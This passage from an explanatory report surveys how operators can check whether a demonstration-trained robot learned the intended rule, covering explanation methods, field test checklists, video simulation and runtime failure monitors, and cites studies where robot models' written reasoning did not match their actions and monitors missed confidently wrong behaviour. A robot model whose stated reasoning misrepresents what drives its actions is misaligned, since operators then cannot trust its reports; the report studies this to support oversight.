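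Another method ranks the demonstrations by their influence on a particular decision. Software estimates how much the network's error on that decision would change if it were retrained with each demonstration left out in turn. If the operator asks about a stop at a barrier, she will probably get a list of other stops at barriers. Each has a cone in it, but she would expect the same list from a vehicle that had learned the barrier rule, so the list gives her no reason to suspect that this one learned to stop for cones.

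To get a concept score, the user collects pictures of something, such as barriers. Software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes these pictures from others, then calculates whether shifting the activity in that direction would raise the score for stopping. The operator would get a score for cones only if she supplied pictures of cones. If her barrier pictures came from the training ground, they would all contain cones too, and "barrier" could get a high score because of the cones.

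### Planted faults in X-rays and dog photos

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested all three methods on image classifiers, not robots. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds.

The researchers planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category, such as the hands of children before puberty. They then added the same signal to images that the network had put in other categories. If more than 85% of these images switched to the category trained with the signal, the network counted as faulty. A network counted as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

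Adebayo and colleagues evaluated heat maps by measuring how similar two maps looked, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The bone-age results below are ranges across four ways of making the maps.

| Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on images with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
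| Faulty and sound networks on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Someone who knew about the tag and picked an image containing it could confirm that the network relied on it. The maps were poor for the blur, even when the person knew about it.

The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't warn this user about it. The scores support this less clearly, since three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which the researchers class as weak similarity. The faulty network's maps did look different from a sound network's, but a user normally has no sound network for comparison, so she wouldn't notice the difference.

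In the third row, maps from networks without the fault also tended to highlight the tag, although those networks didn't rely on it. A map that highlights the cone therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the cone rule.

Concept scores raised fewer false alarms, and they exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or parts of the fingers, the faulty network's scores looked like the sound one's. Adebayo and colleagues also tried software that cuts images into segments and proposes concepts by itself, which might have revealed faults that nobody suspected. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

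### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. These are the median ratings:

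| What participants saw | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who both knew about the signals and saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. People who knew about the signals but saw only predictions still gave it a 4.

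Heat maps and concept scores helped the uninformed group somewhat. With either one, the median rating was 3 for the faulty classifier and stayed at 4 for the sound one, so people seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an operator who feels lukewarm about a vehicle on the last day of training may well send it out anyway. Influential examples made people equally lukewarm about both classifiers.

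### Heat maps that exposed a planted shortcut

Researchers have used explanations to expose shortcuts, as in the well-known case of a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background. But Adebayo and colleagues say that most such successes involved a signal that somebody already knew about or suspected.

The experiment by Greydanus and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because its viewers were not experts and the researchers don't mention telling them what was wrong. The researchers trained agents to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For one agent, they added a row of dots to the top of the screen that encoded an expert player's most likely move, which the agent could copy. For a second agent, the dots were random. Both agents played at least as well as people do, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them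 play.

Thirty-one students watched videos of the two agents, first without heat maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students correctly picked the second agent as having the more robust strategy, and 15 picked the first, which was reading the dots. With the maps, 18 chose correctly and 8 chose wrongly. Most students initially said the first agent mainly used the ball, but after seeing its heat map, 21 of the 31 identified the dots.

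So heat maps can show non-experts a fault they hadn't noticed. That is encouraging for the operator, because a cone is as visible as a dot. But the students had an easier task than she would. They saw a sound agent next to the faulty one, and being asked which was more robust suggested to them that the two differed. The questions were multiple-choice, so the dots were probably among the listed answers. The dots were also out of place in the game, whereas a cone beside a barrier looks normal. Even with these advantages, 13 students didn't pick the right agent.

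Heat maps can also suggest explanations that nobody has tested. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that an agent playing Pong, a simple tennis game, attended to little besides its own paddle. They inferred that it had learned to exploit a completely predictable opponent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers based on heat maps of game-playing agents, and listed this one as untested by experiment.

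A heat map can also be falsely reassuring. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) shows one from which a viewer might conclude that a tennis-racket detector ignores the player. But when the researchers hid the people in pictures that contained both a person and a racket, the detector's answer changed 63% of the time.

Their software tries this with every pair of labeled objects and ranks the results, so the user doesn't have to suspect people in particular. It could find the cones the same way if someone had labeled them in the vehicle's images. Labeling the cones is a much weaker requirement than suspecting them, since someone labeling everything in view would include them without wondering whether they mattered.

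### Information present and information used

Engineers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity. Even if a probe can recover the name of the object a robot is supposed to fetch, the robot may not use that information when it acts.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, show that a robot model can encode which object it was asked for without acting on that information. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four robot models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Two models tested on a real robot did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials, even though probes recovered the newly requested object almost perfectly in both of those models.

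The probes' success is less surprising than it sounds, because they read the part of the network that processes the instruction. They mainly showed that the robot had received and kept the right word, but that word rarely determined where the arm went.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, published in November, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot can locate the named object and still reach for the wrong place. They swapped the requested object with another and looked at attention, a measure of how much one part of a network draws on another. In π0.5, the attention linked to an object's name followed the object to its new place. For a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. But the requested object was the first thing the gripper closed on in only 42 of 200 trials with moved objects. The gripper usually went to where that object had been in training.

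An operator who viewed this attention as a heat map would see the bottle highlighted for the word "bottle". The explanation would look right even though the arm would usually go to the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause by blocking parts of the network. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, by helping the network find the named object, or it can influence the arm directly. By a stricter count, the robot reached correctly 29 times in 200 before any blocking. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, so the robot had been using the object's location. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64, so that route had been pulling the arm back to the familiar place. With the objects in their usual positions, the robot reached the right one 199 times out of 200 even without the direct route, because both routes sent the arm to the same place.

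This is a strong argument for explanations when engineers use them. After Zhang and colleagues found which route caused the trouble, they weakened it and strengthened the other, which raised correct reaches in one set of tests from 22.0% to 52.6% without retraining. But they found it by interfering with the network and counting what the arm did, and the attention map alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion.

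### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some newer models write a short explanation before each movement, such as "the gripper is above the pot, so grasp it." An operator can read this without any training. Unlike a heat map, it seems to give a reason in plain words, though the text may not have much to do with the movement.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot could write a correct plan to pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese instead. On familiar tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures happened because its movements didn't follow those plans.

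Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch between text and movement in a simulated arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA. When the model's text indicated a grasp or a release, the gripper moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the other 76.1%. Timing may explain some of the cases with little movement, since the text can indicate a grasp before the arm has reached the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After the text indicated a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

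Karnik and colleagues also replaced the arm's reasoning text before the arm acted on it. Over 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. None of these differences was significant.

Yet the same model's text can strongly affect what the robot does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, used ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying reasoning that named the right one raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The results probably differ because most of the tasks in Karnik and colleagues' tests can be recognized from the scene, so the robot has little need for the text. If so, the written reasoning is least informative on familiar tasks,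 which are the ones an operator is most likely to watch.

Results for driving models are somewhat better. When Karnik and colleagues used software to steer a driving model toward more accurate reasoning, collisions in difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, so that model's text did influence its driving.

But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, found frequent mismatches in driving models too. They checked whether a model's description fit the scene, whether each reasoning step followed from the one before, and whether the planned path matched both the decision and the reason given for it. A model trained to match expert driving passed every check in 43.4% of cases. Training that also rewarded consistency raised this to 61.4%. In one scene with a cyclist added to the road, the first model wrote that the car should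 slow down but planned a path that sped it up.

A mismatch like that is useful to an operator because she can see it, but agreement is less informative. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce perfectly consistent reasoning while computing its action in some other way. The vehicle on the training ground could write "barrier ahead, stopping" and then stop at all 20 barriers. Every statement would be true and match the vehicle's action, even if it braked because of the cones.

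### What an explanation that looks right is worth

In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the operator's odds started at 3 to 1 in favor of the barrier rule. Suppose a heat map would light up the barrier in 90% of vehicles that learned the barrier rule, but also in 60% of those that learned the cone rule, because the two objects stand so close together. If she sees the barrier light up, her odds rise to

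$$\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6} = 4.5 \text{ to } 1$$

A single stop at a bare barrier would have raised the odds to about 300 to 1. Another 20 heat maps from the same training ground wouldn't raise them that far, because whatever made the first one misleading would probably affect the rest.

If only the cone lights up, the odds against the cone rule become $3 \times 0.1/0.4$, or 0.75 to 1, so its probability rises from 25% to 57%. That is a very good reason to move the cone and let the vehicle approach the barrier again, but it isn't enough to reject the vehicle, given how often sound networks produced false alarms in the X-ray study.

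These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for field operators and robots. The asymmetry is likely to hold wherever a shortcut is next to the thing it stands in for. An odd-looking explanation gives the operator something specific to test, but she has little reason to skip testing when the explanation looks right.

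## Can tests in the field find the fault before the robot is used?

Before relying on a robot, an operator can repeat the job many times in ordinary conditions to estimate the highest failure rate she should expect there. She can also change the conditions to find out which rule the robot follows. She can learn more about the rule from a few well-chosen changes than from hundreds of repetitions, but she has to choose them, and the software that could help her is still used mostly by engineers.

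### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a robot fails in each test run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 25 seconds a run |
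|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 25 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | about 2 hours |

The 25 seconds is an assumption taken from the plant-picking robot in Sena and Howard's study, and it excludes the time needed to reset the scene. A robot that fails one time in four would still complete ten runs without a failure about 6% of the time.

With one failure, the operator needs 93 runs instead of 59 to get the bound down to 5%. If she corrects the fault and the robot retrains, it has a new policy, and strictly speaking she has to start counting runs again.

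The bound also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. Imagine that the vehicle stops at 299 barriers on the training ground, all with cones. Its failure rate at barriers with cones is then probably below 1%. At the depot, where 10 of the 100 barriers have no cone, its overall failure rate is

$$p_{\text{depot}} = 0.9\,p_{\text{cone}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{bare}}$$

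The 299 runs give no information about $p_{\text{bare}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So the failure rate at the depot could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 11%, and two more hours on the training ground would barely narrow that range.

A single test in which the vehicle approaches a barrier without cones could settle which rule it learned. With the figures used earlier, if the vehicle stops, the operator's odds rise to about 300 to 1 in favor of the barrier rule. If it drives on, the odds become about 33 to 1 in favor of the cone rule.

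Random runs at the depot would also expose the fault if bare barriers were common enough. But if only one barrier in 200 is bare, the chance of meeting none in 59 random approaches is 74%. Repeated runs in the real workplace are therefore likely to find common exceptions but miss rare ones.

### A short test session

Sena and Howard found that novices chose their own tests poorly and taught better when the researchers fixed the test positions. This supports giving operators a checklist. The one below changes one thing at a time, so that when the robot does something unexpected, the operator can see the likely cause.

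| What to change | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Leave the table as it is and name a different object | Go to the newly named object |
| Wording | Say "drop the cube inside the bowl" instead of "place it in the bowl" | The same as before |
| Position | Swap the target with another object | Follow the target to its new place |
| Object | Take away the cone, or add a stray marker | The same as before |
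| Lighting | Work at another time of day or switch off a lamp | The same as before |
| Background | Lay a colored cloth on the table | The same as before |

The list needs both changes that should alter the robot's action and changes that shouldn't. A robot that opens the drawer whatever anyone asks would pass every test with cloths and lamps, and only a new instruction would reveal the fault. Similarly, the swap tests described earlier caught robots that had memorized a layout. If the job involves waiting, the operator should also pause the robot halfway through, because a robot that has learned to go by elapsed time may otherwise appear to be counting.

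Researchers already use many of these changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) made several that require no programming: they put plush toys and markers near a real robot's target, changed the background texture, reworded instructions, and tried phrases that mention a second object, such as "take the marker near the cup."

Before each run, the operator should write down what she expects the robot to do. She then can't persuade herself that she expected the result all along, and the run tests her understanding of the robot as well as the robot itself. Prediction tests helped people in Lee and colleagues' study, which is some evidence for this habit. Unexpected successes deserve attention too. If she expected the vehicle to fail to detect a barrier in fog and it stopped, it may be responding to something she hasn't thought of.

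How often should she repeat each change? If the robot follows a shortcut with probability $f$ whenever the shortcut and the intended rule conflict, the chance of seeing this at least once in $k$ runs is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

A single run is enough to reveal that a vehicle always follows the cones. But in Gerigk and colleagues' cup experiment, one robot followed the cup's color in only 17.5% of the trials where the color conflicted with the instruction. Three runs would reveal that fault 44% of the time, and it would take 16 runs to reveal it 95% of the time. Three runs of each change seem a reasonable compromise for a first session. The six changes would then take 18 runs, or under eight minutes of robot time, and the operator could spend longer testing whatever looked odd.

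Changing one thing at a time can miss a fault when the robot relies on two cues and either one is enough. Suppose the vehicle stops for cones or for red stripes. If the operator removes only the cone or covers only the stripes, it still stops. It drives into the barrier only when both cues are missing. So the session should end with a few runs that change several things together. If the robot fails one of these, the operator can put things back one by one until it succeeds again.

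She also has to decide how far the changes should go. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, arranged them on a ladder of four levels for robots that watch a video of a person and then do the task themselves:

- The robot has the same objects in the same places.
- The objects are the same, but somebody has moved them.
- The objects look different but are of the same kind, such as loose tea instead of a tea bag.
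- An object with another function has to serve the same purpose, such as a water tap instead of a teapot for filling a cup.

Across nine models, performance held steady over the first three levels and collapsed at the fourth. These robots learned from video, so the pattern may not hold for a robot that an operator has steered through the job. A collapse at the fourth level also isn't always a fault, since few people need a tea-making robot to work without a teapot. But "the right action" becomes less exact as the scene changes. The robot can copy the motion in the same scene, but with the tap it has to achieve the same purpose in a different way. The operator should therefore decide what would count as right before she watches.

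When a test exposes a fault, the operator can demonstrate the right action in that situation and retrain the robot. She should then test it with a fresh example, such as another bare barrier in a different place, because the robot may have learned the right action only for the example she showed it. Tests that could do damage need a foam barrier, an empty area or a slower arm.

We inferred the design of this session from separate experiments, and no study described here has tried it as a whole. We don't know how many faulty robots operators would catch with it, how many sound ones they would reject, or whether writing down predictions helps someone who taught the robot herself. Like any checklist, it can also miss the object that matters. "Take away an object" covers the cones only if the operator removes them, and a busy scene may contain dozens of objects.

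### Rehearsing in a generated video

A computer can try far more changes than a person can set up. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to do this without building each scene by hand. Google DeepMind started with Veo 2, a model that generates video, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given the robot's camera images and planned movements, the model predicts what the cameras will see next. The policy responds to those predicted images, and the cycle repeats until the simulated attempt ends.

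To test a change, the researchers asked an image editor, in ordinary words, to add an object or a different background to an image from the robot's overhead camera. Another model filled in the views from the side and wrist cameras. The policy then ran for eight seconds in the edited scene, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

The tests covered four kinds of change: a colored cloth, a small plush toy, a large plush toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. Real trials with matching props confirmed this. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which is encouraging but only a rough estimate, since it is based on four kinds of change. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, so the simulator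 is better for finding which change does the most harm than for estimating how often the robot will fail.

The videos may be more useful to an operator than the correlation. In one video, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but approached a banana instead. Much of its trouble with unfamiliar objects came from steering toward more familiar ones. An operator who saw only a low success rate might have concluded that the robot couldn't grip the brush and given it more practice at gripping.

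Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behavior. They generated scenes paired with requests, then had a language model keep only those that contained a hazard, were ambiguous, and required both the image and the request to work out what was safe. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot did both again when the researchers set up the scenes with real props. This is the strongest case for testing on a computer first, because discovering such faults with a real person could injure them.

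The simulator has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere. A strange result could therefore be an error in the video model, so someone has to repeat the test on the real robot. Eight seconds is also too short for many jobs.

### Searching for failures automatically

In these experiments, people chose which kinds of change to test. The next step is for software to run the policy, find the tests where it does badly, and generate more like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training methods do something similar with game levels. *FATE-VLA* (2026) applies failure-aware test generation to vision-language-action models.

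A search like this needs a simulator, a measure of success and a set of changes to combine. The measure and the changes both limit which shortcuts it can find. If the score counts only whether the vehicle keeps moving, the search will report potholes but never a missed barrier. Software that can vary the light, the road surface and the weather won't find the cone rule unless it can also remove cones. Nobody has to suspect the cones beforehand, though, because the software could remove every object in turn, much as Plumb and colleagues' software hid objects in photos.

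Scoring thousands of attempts by hand would take too much work, so researchers want to use vision-language models, which can answer questions about images and video. In a 2024 experiment that Agia reports, GPT-4o labeled every successful attempt at closing a box a failure when it was given single images. With video, it correctly identified 91% of the successes and 77% of the failures. Models have improved a lot since then, and *FailBench* (2026) tests how reliably they judge a robot's success.

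### Monitors that predict failure

If testing misses a fault, a monitor might still catch it while the robot works. During rehearsals, a monitor could also flag runs for the operator to look at again. Most monitors check for either unfamiliar input or hesitation.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine measures of unfamiliarity and hesitation. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly generated network, using only what the robot sensed during successful runs. When their outputs differ, the robot is probably seeing something new. To measure hesitation, they have the policy propose many next movements and check how scattered these are. Two tight groups are fine, because the robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but a wide scatter suggests that the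 robot is lost.

Agia's monitor compares successive plans. A robot usually plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few, and plans again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the monitor raises an alarm. A vision-language model also uses the video to assess whether the robot is making progress.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
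|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, both signs required, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Römer and colleagues, both signs required, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |
| Römer and colleagues, either sign enough, stricter threshold | 98% | 82% |
| Agia, plan comparison alone, real robot pushing a chair | 80% | 10% |
| Agia, plan comparison and video, same robot | 100% | 10% |

Römer and colleagues averaged their figures over three simulated and two real tasks. Agia's chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so its 10% false-alarm rate represents one false alarm.

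False alarms matter more once the robot works well. If it fails in 5 of 100 runs, the sensitive version of Römer and colleagues' monitor would catch four or five of the failures but also interrupt about 33 of the 95 successes, so only one alarm in eight would be real. With the stricter version, about one in five would be real. An operator who gets so many false alarms may well start ignoring them all.

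The monitor can also become unreliable when the surroundings change. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested one that uses a robot model's internal activity to detect failures, after training on recorded successes and failures. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On a real robot running π0, the monitor prepared in familiar conditions averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds when the scenes changed, below the 0.73 it would have scored by calling every run a failure.

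That comparison is a little unfair, because 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed, so a monitor that always raises the alarm scores well despite being useless. Still, 0.41 is poor. Preparing the monitor on changed scenes and reworded instructions raised it to 0.54. With another model, π0-FAST, the same preparation raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. The operator could therefore use the same props to test the robot and to prepare its monitor.

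### Robots that ask for help

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains software to request help when the robot needs it. The software measures π0-FAST's uncertainty about each small piece of the robot's next movement and learns which patterns precede trouble. For training, an expert reviewed the recordings and marked every step that did not advance the task. In familiar conditions, the trained software requested help at 78% of the steps that needed it, and 80% of its requests were justified.

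An operator is more likely to have time to record only whether each run succeeded. The software caught just 19% of the steps that needed help when it was trained on those records. It did better when Karli and colleagues judged it on whole runs, and it interrupted successful runs less often. All versions got worse when the researchers moved objects or introduced new ones.

Other designs try to improve the signal. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes between unfamiliar scenes, ambiguous instructions and instructions that don't match the scene, then has the robot act, reason further or decline. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) slightly alters the model's weights and checks whether its actions still agree. This doesn't require recordings of failures, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect. *CalVLA* (2026)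 trains the robot's confidence estimates on the outcomes of its attempts. This separated failures from successes better than several alternatives, but the robot's average success rate fell.

### Why a confident mistake can pass unnoticed

When a vehicle that has learned the cone rule reaches a bare barrier, every movement it proposes is "drive on." Its proposals aren't scattered and each plan agrees with the last, so neither check detects the fault. Römer and colleagues' main design raises an alarm only when the scene looks strange and the proposals are scattered, so it would raise no alarm here, however strange the scene looked.

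A monitor that only checks whether a scene is unfamiliar has a better chance of catching the fault, since no demonstration showed a barrier without a cone. But many monitors measure unfamiliarity from the policy network's internal activity, not from the camera image. If the network has learned to ignore barriers, its activity at a bare barrier may look much like its activity on a familiar open road, and the monitor could miss the fault.

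The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the model's internal activity is far from what it was in training or if successive plans disagree. On six real tasks, it often matched or beat slower methods, and it added only 1% to 2% to the robot's computing time. But *VLA-FAIL* warns that the monitor can miss a robot that is "confidently stopping or ignoring a language instruction." The robot that went for the pear when told to fetch the peach would be an example.

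In Agia's tests on simulated tasks where robots mostly failed by consistently doing the wrong thing, the plan comparison caught 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, while false alarms rose by 7%. The model helped because it could compare the video with a description of the task. The other signals compare the robot only with its own past behavior, so they can miss a wrong rule that it has followed all along.

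So the best hope for catching the cone rule automatically is a separate model, but someone has to include in its instructions that the vehicle should stop at barriers. If the written task is only "drive to the gate," the model could rate the vehicle as making good progress until it hits the barrier. The model may also be too slow. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer in Agia's tests, which is fast enough to catch a robot that has wandered off but not to stop one that is about to crash. Newer models may be faster, but the delay hardly matters during rehearsal, since the operator can have the recordings judged afterward.

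### Who can use these tools today?

| Tool | What it needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs in the workplace | The robot, time and a safe way to fail | An operator alone |
| Test session with planned changes | A few props and knowledge of the job | An operator alone |
| Vision-language model that reviews recordings | A camera and a precise description of the task | An operator, once someone has set it up |
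| Monitor that reads the model's internal activity | Access to the model and recordings of its runs | An engineer installs it, and the operator responds to alarms |
| Generated video | The policy, a video model trained on robot recordings, and people to score the results | An engineering team |
| Automatic failure search | A simulator and a measure of success | An engineer |

Whether a test can be used in the field depends mainly on access to the model. Seligmann and colleagues' monitor also needs the data used to fine-tune the robot, which a company that bought a finished product may not have. Römer and colleagues' method needs less data, about ten successful runs of each real task, which an operator could easily record for an engineer.

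The operator could also help with the simulator. Choromanski and colleagues' method starts from a single real image and takes editing instructions in plain language. Before the vehicle goes into service, she could steer it around the depot by remote control and save its camera images at every barrier. An engineer with a suitable video model could then start the tests from those images, which would include the ten barriers without cones even if nobody had noticed them.

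## What have military experiments measured?

Since at least 2017, U.S. Army researchers have used demonstrations, ratings and dialogue to work toward robots that soldiers can teach and rely on the same day, without an engineer nearby. They mostly measured how well the robot or software did its task. That is a sensible start, but a robot can score well while its teacher misunderstands what it learned. The Army's assessment of the Command Post of the Future, which Myers and colleagues describe, also didn't test this understanding. Soldiers rated how useful the learned procedures were.

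### Learning where to drive

In *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2018), Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment taught a small wheeled robot behaviors such as keeping to the edge of a road. Their longer 2022 article of the same title adds more behaviors and a way to correct the robot while it operates.

The robot uses cameras and a laser scanner to map road, grass and obstacles, including how close each patch of ground is to each of these. A person then drives it with a game controller. The software looks for reward weights $\theta$ that make the person's paths likely. If $\phi_\zeta$ is the total amount of each feature along a path $\zeta$, then

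$$P(\zeta) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi_\zeta}$$

Training changes the weights in the direction

$$\phi_{\text{human}} - \phi_{\text{expected}}$$

The first term counts the features on the person's paths, and the second is the expected count on the robot's paths under its current weights. If the person's paths contain more road than the robot's would, the weight for road goes up.

To score the robot, the researchers had a person drive between the same two places. They then averaged the distance from each point on the robot's path to the nearest point on the person's. They used the same measure for a standard planner that only avoids obstacles.

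| Behavior | Demonstrations | Result compared with the standard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the road edge | 6 | Closer to the person's path on 8 of 9 new routes |
| Stay hidden beside buildings | 4 | 1.4 m from the person's path on average, compared with 5.2 m |
| Keep to the road edge but avoid danger zones | 12 | Closer on all 3 routes, by 0.02 to 0.27 m |

This is good evidence that the robot learned something useful from a few drives, but the standard planner was easy to beat because it had no information about terrain or danger zones. Each trial also began with the person's drive, which filled in the robot's map of the route.

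The learned behavior did worse on only one route. The robot had learned to keep to the road edge at a site surrounded by grass. On one run in a mock village, its map showed no grass beside the road, and it left the road. Wigness and colleagues suspect that sparse grass and a narrow road caused the poor results there. If so, grass had the same role as the cones. A driver who had watched the robot only at the first site would have had little reason to expect it to leave the road.

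The correction experiment is more encouraging about watching a robot and correcting its mistakes. The robot started with no training, and after three demonstrations of driving along the road edge, it drove into the grass. The teacher saw this and gave a fourth demonstration. The software retrained for at most 30 seconds, and the robot then followed the road edge. When the researchers added danger zones to the map, the robot planned a path through one until the teacher gave two more demonstrations.

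When a robot has been taught two behaviors, a soldier may also not know which it will follow if they conflict. In an interview with Marshall (2018), Rogers described a robot that had learned to stay off the grass and then also had to avoid a sniper's view. If the only route hidden from the sniper crosses grass, the robot can't do both, and a soldier who has watched it do each separately can't tell from those runs which it will do.

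In *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers*, Brady (2018) wrote that soldiers would ultimately be able to rely on robots "with more confidence." The experiments measured paths but did not measure anyone's confidence or test whether that confidence was justified.

### Ground that no demonstration covered

A demonstration may also leave out a type of terrain. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that trains where there is no water. Both terms in the training rule are then zero for water, so the weight for water stays at its initial value.

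Wigness and colleagues drew their starting weights at random between −5 and 5. Suppose every starting value is equally likely, road ends up with a weight of 3, and water keeps its starting weight. There is then a 20% chance that the robot values water more than road, and its teacher would see nothing wrong until the robot reached a pond.

Ellis and colleagues calculate how probable many different sets of weights are, given the demonstrations. They then score how uncertain each terrain's weight remains, from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the robot gives that terrain the lowest reward available. In simulation, this kept the robot entirely off dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios, without more demonstrations.

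A similar measure might flag the cones if somebody had listed them as a feature. But Ellis and colleagues use the uncertainty to choose the robot's route. A soldier would also need to see that uncertainty and understand what it meant.

### Tuning a robot from one drive

*APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) kept a robot's existing navigation software and used a demonstration only to adjust its settings, such as top speed and the safety margin around obstacles. Engineers normally adjust these settings by trial and error.

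The software first divides the drive into stretches where the surroundings and the driving are similar. For each stretch $D_k$, it looks for the settings $\theta$ that best reproduce what the driver did:

$$\theta_k^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,a)\in D_k} \lVert a - G_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is what the robot senses, $a$ is the driver's command, and $G_\theta(x)$ is the command the navigation software would give with those settings. A small neural network then learns to recognize which kind of stretch the robot is in, so the robot can switch settings as it drives.

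A robot learned its settings from one 52-second drive through a maze. With those settings, it got through every section in all ten trials and averaged 43 seconds for the whole maze, faster than the driver. With the manufacturer's settings, it failed in the narrow corridor eight times out of ten. The method also worked on a second robot in an office hallway, where the learned settings matched the driver's commands more closely than settings that roboticists had spent several days tuning.

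A person can read part of what the robot learned. Its speed limit was 0.25 meters per second in the corridor and 1.59 in the open, and a soldier could easily notice if those numbers were swapped. But she couldn't tell from them what the neural network treats as a corridor. A readable rule about barriers has the same weakness when it relies on a network to recognize them.

The teacher in both experiments was one of the researchers, who had played video games but didn't know how the navigation software worked. That is a fair test of whether teaching requires engineering knowledge, but it doesn't show how well soldiers would teach. The Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020) listed soldier drivers as a next step.

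The same press release describes success in "other tight corridors," but the reported maze trials took place in the maze where the teacher had driven. Several of the same researchers later acknowledged in *APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) that learning from demonstration restricts a robot to the environment it trained in, and they proposed practice in many simulated environments instead.

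### Teaching by saying "good" or "bad"

Some tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people train a program to play an Atari bowling game by rating its play as they watched.

A neural network, $\hat H(s,a)$, learns to predict the rating a person would give to action $a$ in situation $s$, and the program picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Each rating $h$ contributes this loss:

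$$w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

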